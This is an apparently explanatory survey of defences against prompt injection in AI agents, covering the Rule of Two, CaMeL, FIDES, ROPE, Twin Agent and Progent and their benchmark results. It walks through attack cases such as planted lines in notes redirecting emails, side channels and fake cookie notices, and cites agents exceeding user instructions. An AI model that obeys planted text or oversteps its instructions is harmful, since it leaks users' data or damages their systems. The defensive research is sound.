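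The designer could instead let the agent hold the card and book without asking, but show it only trusted sources, such as an employer's list of approved hotels. The agent would miss a cheaper hotel that isn't on the list. Its safety would also depend on who actually wrote the text it reads. Hotels often supply the descriptions that a booking service displays, and outsiders can send calendar invitations with hidden instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest that a booking agent should see which times are free but not the descriptions of events. Even if no input is malicious, the agent could pay for a non-refundable room in the wrong month, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check the booking.

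An agent may also switch pairs during a session. The travel agent could read hotel sites without any private data, then lose its internet connection before opening her calendar to compare dates. The connection must stay off because any hostile text is still in the context window. To book, the agent would need a new session that received only the dates and the hotel's number in a list. A free-text note saved in the agent's memory could carry hostile text into the new session.

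### Willison's objection to "safe"

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between any two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private. He regretted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without it, such as one running in a tight sandbox, can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

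Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it lets an agent with this pair do much less than the pair's description suggests. Once an agent can make a binding booking, the reservation system matters to the traveller, so a travel agent without sensitive access could do little more than research. His test also covers only the user's security. The Medicare portal mattered a great deal, but not to the OpenAI researchers using the agent.

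### Designs that remove or restrict a property

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, describe six designs that put such limits into an agent's structure. Their shared principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. (Two of the designs, which divide the work between two models or have the model write a program, belong with CaMeL in the next section.)

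The simplest design gives the model a fixed menu of actions. The model matches the user's request to one of them, ordinary software carries it out, and the result never goes back to the model. A travel company's assistant might offer "show my booking", "change my dates" and "cancel". The model reads no outside content, so text hidden in a hotel's listing can't reach it. But the developers have to anticipate every request, and the agent loses most of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

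In a second design, the model writes its plan before reading anything untrusted, and the software then refuses any tool call outside the plan. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, although it can change what the email says. The agent can still act within the plan, and a careless plan may let an attacker do a lot. In the paper's example of a file assistant, a plan that permits only searching for and moving files would still let an attacker move sensitive files to a public network drive. The agent also can't change its plan when it learns something unexpected.

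Processing each document separately stops one document from affecting how the model handles another. For the Lisbon trip, the software would start a separate model for each hotel, give it no tools, and accept only a few fixed fields from it, such as price, distance from the centre and whether breakfast is included. Ordinary code would then compare the hotels. A dishonest hotel could lie about its own price but couldn't discredit its rivals or ask for the traveller's card number. But if the traveller cares about street noise and nobody created a field for it, the comparison will leave it out.

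Context minimisation deletes text that the model no longer needs. It is useful when the user's message may be hostile, perhaps because the user pasted it from an attacker's website. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to grant a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so the instructions can no longer affect the wording or the price. If the model also passes along a summary of the message, that summary can carry the instructions unless the software limits the summary to fixed fields.

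Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess these designs through ten case studies rather than attacks on working systems, so the paper doesn't measure how much each design reduces an agent's usefulness. The reasoning is easy to check, though, and doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker words the instruction. They recommend combining several designs in agents built for one application, because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models.

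### What an approver needs to see

Meta's exception for human approval relies on a person being able to recognise a harmful action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an ordinary approval prompt makes this almost impossible. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

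The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 actions each, half of them forbidden. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
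| The same, with the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last type of prompt quoted the user's restriction, stated the exact transfer, and explained in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from providing more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions, although half of their decisions involved one. Such actions are rare in ordinary work, so people are probably less alert to them there.

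The software that traced each file's history did better when it blocked actions itself. With one model, it reduced the number of runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Under a fixed set of attacks designed to evade the software, 12 runs ended in a forbidden action instead of 6.

Some information is hard to show in an approval prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can encode stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful user could approve the email containing them. A coding agent can avoid the prompt by adding a malicious package to a program's list of requirements and leaving the user to install it. Short commands can also hide what they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine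 but runs whatever the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage in that study. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

### Which actions deserve a prompt

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. For the travel agent, the software would allow searches, ask for approval before a non-refundable payment, and always block sending a passport number to an unknown address. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that the approval prompt show whether the user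 could recover from the action.

Disclosure is irreversible even when no data changes, so a designer who considers only deletions and payments will overlook it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an email that stays within the company could do harm, because an attacker could use it to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore a security alert.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the company's count in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users were inattentive. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw one clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50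 or more prompts.

The decline fits habituation, where people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. But 17% is already very low, so habituation can't be the whole explanation. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic's users did show signs of impatience in real work, though. By June 2026, almost half of those using the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, often one broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

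People scrutinise some requests more closely than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been about design choices rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. This suits the design in which software holds the agent to its plan. The traveller could approve "find a hotel under €150 and reserve it", but she would still need a second prompt before payment, because she approved the plan before anyone knew which hotel it would be.

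### Irreversible actions and the problem of scale

Interrupting someone for half a minute before an irreversible action is a small burden compared with an accident like the one at PocketOS, and the person may know something the software has no access to, such as which customer is about to arrive. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, because in its earlier tests the classifier in auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In those misses, the classifier usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

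Few people review that carefully, which is the main argument on the other side. In the experiment, the testers blocked only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so their review would have added very little to the classifier's. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

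The time spent on approval also grows with the number of agents. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes ten irreversible actions a day, reviewers who need 33 seconds per decision will spend about 92 hours a day on them, the full-time work of eleven or twelve people. Those people would see thousands of harmless requests for every harmful one, and their attention would likely lapse. Approval therefore makes most sense for a handful of irreversible actions per person per day. A company with more than that could make some of them reversible, for example by delaying deletions or choosing refundable bookings.

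Meta hopes "oversight agents" will eventually take over some approvals. This is a questionable way to satisfy the rule, which is meant to avoid relying on models to recognise attacks. In August 2026 Willison discussed a failure in which auto mode's classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. He agreed with the advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no cloud credentials.

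### Useful agents that the rule forbids

An inbox assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches old messages and sends replies has all three properties, so the rule doesn't allow it to work unsupervised. The same applies to a coding agent that reads public bug reports, sees private code and publishes changes, and to a customer service agent that reads complaints, looks up accounts and issues refunds. Meta acknowledges that some of the most sought-after uses don't fit the rule well, especially background processes for which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

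An AI travel agent would be especially valuable when an airline cancels a flight at 3 a.m. It could read the notice, find another flight and pay before the seats sold out, while the traveller slept. Under the rule, it would have to wake her up. Her travel company could build a narrower agent that accepts cancellations only as coded messages from the airline's system, compares flights by fixed fields such as price and arrival time, and pays through software that enforces a spending limit. That agent could rebook most cancelled flights, but it couldn't act on an email from a small hotel saying that its boiler had broken down.

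## CaMeL: tracking where each piece of data came from

Under the Rule of Two, an agent that has read a stranger's email must be restricted in everything it does afterwards. Most of those actions are harmless, and software could allow more of them if it could detect which ones the stranger's text had affected. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks that influence by recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

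### Two models instead of one

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which suggested dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between them.

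Suppose the office worker asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as `$VAR2`. The privileged model outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the text on the worker's screen. If the email contains a hidden order to delete the mailbox, the order reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

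Willison made one exception, for answers from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint". The controller may show these to the privileged model because it can check that they are on the list. He still called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

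Debenedetti and colleagues found a further gap, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The worker asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the name and address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller then sends the document to the attacker.

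The attacker in this example changed only a value that one step of the plan uses. Security engineers call the steps and their order the control flow, and the values that pass between them the data flow. Willison's design protects the control flow but not the data flow. A parameterised database query has the same limitation, since it doesn't check whether the visitor typed someone else's name.

### How CaMeL runs a request

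CaMeL keeps the two models and adds information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, then checks those labels before using the data.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It does this before the system reads anything from outside.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
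3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that these labels, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities, record the value's sources and its permitted readers.
4. When a line computes a new value from older ones, the new value inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy is a short Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. After a denial, the system can ask the user.

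For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the worker, Bob and their colleague Carol can all read the notes, but only the worker and Bob can read the document. The policy for `send_email` allows a message if every recipient may read the attachment. In the second run, Carol has pasted text from a stranger's email into the notes, including a hidden line that gives a false address for Bob.

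| Value or call | Sources | Permitted readers | Normal run | Run with a planted address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | Worker, Bob, Carol | Genuine notes | Notes with a hidden line |
| `name` | Notes file | Worker, Bob, Carol | Project plan | Project plan |
| `address` | Notes file | Worker, Bob, Carol | Bob's address | Attacker's address |
| `document` | Document store, notes file | Worker, Bob | The plan | The plan |
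| `send_email` | | | Allowed, because Bob may read the plan | Denied, because the attacker may not |

The labels are identical in both runs because the interpreter only compares the address with the list of readers and doesn't try to detect the attack. The quarantined model has followed the attacker's instruction completely, so a more persuasive instruction would achieve nothing more.

The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that the agent fetches a salary file and sends it to Bob. The policy denies this too if Bob isn't allowed to read the salary file. But if the attacker picks a document that Bob may read, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong file.

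This policy is too strict in the common case where Bob asks for the document because he has no access to it. The normal run then fails too, and the system has to ask the worker. Willison describes a different policy, which allows the email if the user already trusts the recipient's address. The normal run then succeeds if Bob is in the worker's contacts. But on its own, this policy would also allow the email if a planted line caused the system to send Bob the salary file.

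### What the guarantee covers

The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, so nothing the agent reads later can add a tool call, reorder the calls or rewrite the conditions between them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this property control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Outside text can still change the values in a call or determine which of the program's existing branches runs. In these cases, CaMeL guarantees only that it will block any call whose labels violate the policy for that tool.

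*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of AI agents, includes a proof that changing data with an untrusted label cannot change any value that passes a test for being trusted. In the paper's CaMeL example, a recipient's address extracted from an email therefore keeps the email's untrusted label.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the system's own instructions are trustworthy, that the labels are correct and that the interpreter works properly. It doesn't cover the privileged model's own mistakes. If that model misread a request and wrote a program that deleted the wrong storage volume, all the data in the program could still be labelled as trusted, so CaMeL's labels would do little to prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS.

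### Results on AgentDojo

Most research on these designs uses the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks take place in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each security test combines an ordinary task, such as forwarding a summary of unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacks appear where an outsider's text naturally would, for example in the body of an email. After each test, fixed code checks what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email or moved money, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

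With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, which increases what the company pays to run it.

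The loss can be much larger with a weaker model. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. The test allowed the planner three attempts instead of the usual ten, but the original result for this model was also low, at about 35%. Writing a whole program correctly without seeing any of the data is hard, so stronger models should reduce the loss.

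Most AgentDojo tasks also suit CaMeL's approach. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classifies only about 20 of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to see what it has read before choosing its next action. But *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that requires the agent to change its plan along the way.

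AgentDojo is a static test, as Narisetty and colleagues warn. CaMeL should resist adaptive attacks better than the model-level defences did, because rewording an instruction does not change its label. An attacker who knew the design would instead look for a wrong label, a loose policy or a way to leak data without breaking any policy. Good results on AgentDojo are weak evidence that CaMeL would withstand these attacks.

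### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a related system called FIDES. Every value has an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be public or secret or can list the permitted readers. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The table gives examples, including for a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the data.

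| Type of label | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Confidentiality | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Permitted readers | Ann, Bob, Carol | Bob, Carol, Dan | Bob, Carol |
| Possible writers | Ann, Bob, Carol | Bob, Carol, Dan | Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan |

When two documents are combined, the list of permitted readers shrinks, because someone who may see only one of them should not receive the whole result. Anyone who could alter either document could have influenced the result, so the list of writers grows to include them all.

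This rule is very cautious when applied to a language model. Software can't reliably work out which parts of the context window affected an output, so the output's label is the join of the labels on everything in the window. Once the window contains an email from a stranger, every later output is labeled untrusted.

FIDES can apply two basic policies before a tool call. One allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it was made in a trusted context. The other allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it. The second policy doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the agent, but it limits what data the attacker can extract.

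FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted by storing untrusted tool results in variables, as in Willison's design, while letting the planner see trusted results. For example, a user may ask the agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner never sees the emails or the summary, so its decision to send the message is trusted. The colleague's name is also trusted because it came from the request. Only the message text is untrusted, and a hostile email could still make it misleading or empty.

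CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, but FIDES plans one step at a time, and its planner may read the contents of a variable. Once it does, its context becomes untrusted and the policies block many later actions. To avoid this, the planner can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry when any of the emails proposes a meeting, the quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. A separate query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which is passed to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. A hostile email could create a bogus meeting but could not make the agent do something unrelated. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests.

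The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each version completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Environment | No protection | Labels and policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text restored some of the task completion lost to the policies in every category except travel. Many travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

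Against the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With the policies switched off, 21 still succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable with hostile content and acting on it. With the policies on, AgentDojo recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real success.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine two copies of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

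if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means that the two copies look the same to someone who can see only public data. In other words, that sequence of calls never copies a secret into a public place. However, the agent might run a different sequence because of a secret, and an observer could learn something from the difference. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter property that rules this out, but it would essentially forbid the agent from doing anything publicly visible once it had used a tool that might read a secret.

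### What labels miss

A side channel leaks data through the agent's observable behaviour. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that fetches a public web page as many times as a secret number specifies. The website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even though no request contains it. A program can also reveal one bit by stopping with an error only when a secret meets some condition, or reveal more through the time it takes to run. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. Tallam and Miller suggest capping loops whose length depends on a secret, or asking the user to confirm tool calls inside them, but either measure would interrupt some legitimate programs.

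False text in an answer is harder to stop. A planted instruction can make the quarantined model write a misleading summary or tell the worker to phone a fraudulent number, without a tool call that a policy could check. FIDES normally treats answers to the user as harmless, but developers can apply policies to them too. EchoLeak is a good reason to do so, because the answer itself contained the image link that sent the data out.

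CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's own words as trusted. If the user pastes in a paragraph from a website, any hostile text in it is labelled as trusted too. Willison pointed out in 2023 that an attack could also persuade the user to copy a string of encoded private data and paste it into the attacker's website. Tallam and Miller propose a separate label for uploaded files, which would keep their contents out of irreversible actions but wouldn't help with text pasted directly into the request.

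Somebody also has to supply the first labels. An email system records the sender and recipients, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the email may since have been shared more widely. AgentDojo has no labels, so they treated a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the places attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues say that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but every forgotten label would then block legitimate work.

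Debenedetti and colleagues conceded that users also have to write and update the policies. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has "enough trouble" thinking through such policies himself. Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules in a company with hundreds of internal tools.

CaMeL also checks its policies one tool call at a time. A security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only when it reaches the disconnection, after the company has paid for all the earlier analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs and gives the planner an example of what would go wrong, so that the planner can correct the program. But the check simplifies loops and may reject some safe programs.

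Labels can reduce the number of human approvals an agent needs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES. An ordinary agent in a serious setting asks a person before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails its policy. On AgentDojo, even basic labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own system, Prudentia, which gives the planner information about the labels and policies, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

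Prudentia can also prompt the user to confirm that a piece of text can be trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email also contains an eleventh item hidden in white text and the user misses it, approving the email approves that item too.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL can't write a program in advance for a request like "Do what John's email asks", because the steps are in the email. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. A person can approve the steps, but this brings back the approval fatigue the design was meant to reduce.

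Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, since they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of the best undefended models.

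CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. The effect of calling `send_email` is known in advance, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. An attacker can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent then follows its planned branch for closing cookie notices, clicks the advertisement, and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a later system, COBRA, completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for Foerster and colleagues' system.

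### Twin Agent and ROPE

Two systems from 2026 let the agent adapt its plan as it works, so they lose fewer tasks. The attacks in the table come from fixed sets.

| System | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Successful attacks, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% and 30.9% | 41.5% and 0% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% and 62.9% | 41.5% and 0.1% |
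| Twin Agent | SWE-bench (software repairs), GPT-5.2 | 61.2% and 62.5% | 97.0% and 0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% and 36.7% | 49.6% and 0.3% |

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent lets a small amount of outside information reach the part of the system that acts. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions. A Safe Agent takes those actions but receives only hints of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark, from the Explore Agent. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so a hint only has to add what is missing, such as which function in a program contains the bug.

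The architecture enforces the character limit, but the rest of the protection depends on models. Hu and colleagues assume that a strong model is hard to hijack with so few words, and they add a detector that screens each hint. To test this, they optimised malicious hints and planted them in bug reports. In a separate test, the Explore Agent copied such hints word for word every time. In full runs, the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. None of the 11 attacks worked again when the researchers repeated each run five times, which suggests that chance played a large part. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent on SWE-bench and has no formal guarantee.

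ROPE, by Ma and colleagues, lets the agent read outside text and choose its own steps, but checks the values it uses for sensitive parameters of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted information selects a rule for each of these parameters. A rule may require the value to appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's protected records. Before each call that changes something or sends data out, ordinary code searches the permitted texts for the exact value.

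Ma and colleagues prove that no value found only in text an attacker could have written can reach a parameter with such a rule, provided that the platform's records of origin are accurate and nobody has left a sensitive parameter off the list. Attacks that an automated program had optimised against ROPE did hardly any better than the fixed ones. (The next section covers Progent, which checks tool calls against permission rules.)

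The proof does not cover free text such as the body of a message. Across all the tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a legitimate destination. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

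ROPE also depends on a capable model to select the rules. When cheaper models selected them, attacks succeeded up to 5.8% of the time. Ma and colleagues reduced this to zero by preventing the model from loosening any default rule, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of the tasks.

Even with a good model, ROPE refuses some ordinary requests. In one test, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have forged, so ROPE blocked the payment although the bill was genuine. The user could have included the account number in the request, but she would have had to open the bill herself to find it.

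## Progent: permission rules checked at every tool call

CaMeL and ROPE both depend on knowing where a value came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler control that doesn't track this. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. A shop could use it to let an agent refund €50 but not €500, whatever the agent has read.

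### What a reference monitor has to do

Progent is a form of reference monitor, a kind of checkpoint that J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues list its three requirements:

- The system must invoke it for every access. A rule on the refund tool is useless if the agent also has a command line that can contact the payment service directly.
- It must be tamper-proof. If the rules are in a file that the agent can edit, an attacker who steers the agent can edit them too.
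- It must be small enough for someone to verify. A programmer can check a short piece of code line by line, but nobody can do this with a language model. A model that judges tool calls, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, therefore doesn't qualify.

A monitor that meets all three requirements enforces its policy exactly, including any mistakes in the policy.

### A policy for a refund agent

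Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent to read a customer's complaint about a broken kettle in order 1042 and refund up to €50. In plain pseudocode, the policy might be:

```
forbid issue_refund    when amount > 200
allow  read_complaint  when order = 1042
allow  issue_refund    when order = 1042 and amount <= 50
```

The agent reads the complaint and requests `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=45)`. Progent finds the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first. The amount is not above 200, so the first rule doesn't apply. Both conditions of the last rule are true, so Progent allows the refund.

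Suppose the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund €450, and the agent follows it. The call `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=450)` matches the "forbid" rule, so Progent blocks it. Progent would also block a refund of €120, although no rule forbids it, because it blocks every call that no rule allows. This default also covers tools that the policy doesn't mention, such as one for sending email. After blocking a call, Progent can end the task, ask the user or return an error message. Shi and colleagues normally return a message with the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

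The shop would write the first rule itself and apply it to every task. Rules written for a single task cannot override a fixed prohibition like this.

### Changing the rules during a task

Few people would write new rules for every request, so Progent can have a language model write them. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside data. But some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the tools it will need depend on the contents of an email it hasn't read yet.

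Progent therefore allows updates. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need changing, without seeing the result of the call. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. The result may be hostile, so ordinary software then checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ is the proposed policy. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks this for all possible arguments. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it.

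For example, the agent may learn from the complaint that the kettle cost €45. Lowering the refund limit from €50 to €45 only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once. Raising the limit to €100 needs approval, however persuasive the customer was. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, which should reduce the fatigue of approving every step. The solver guarantees that nobody can add permissions without approval, but it can't check whether the approver understood the change.

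### Fitting Progent to an existing agent

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent can be added with a few extra lines of code. Users can also run Progent as a proxy, a separate program that relays messages between the agent, its model and its tools. To do this, they change only the addresses the agent connects to. Shi and colleagues used the proxy with the coding agent OpenHands without changing the agent's own code.

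The proxy fails the first requirement of a reference monitor if the agent has built-in tools, because calls to those tools bypass the proxy. The version inside the agent's code can check those calls, but only the agent's developer can install it.

### The drop from 39.9% to 1.0%

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies. It completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

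The 1.0% rate comes from a test in which Progent approved every update automatically, to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. Automatic approval did better because many updates tightened the rules. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address. Real reviewers miss some forbidden actions, as the volunteers in the invoice experiment did.

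Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that try to make the agent recommend a different hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could simply change it, and that even a person couldn't detect this. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permission rules, but it favors Progent in a comparison with ROPE, whose results include such attacks.

Progent also helped with models that already resisted attacks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The model's own resistance and Progent's rules work well together because an attack has to trick the model into making a tool call that the rules allow.

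### Two independent tests with adaptive attackers

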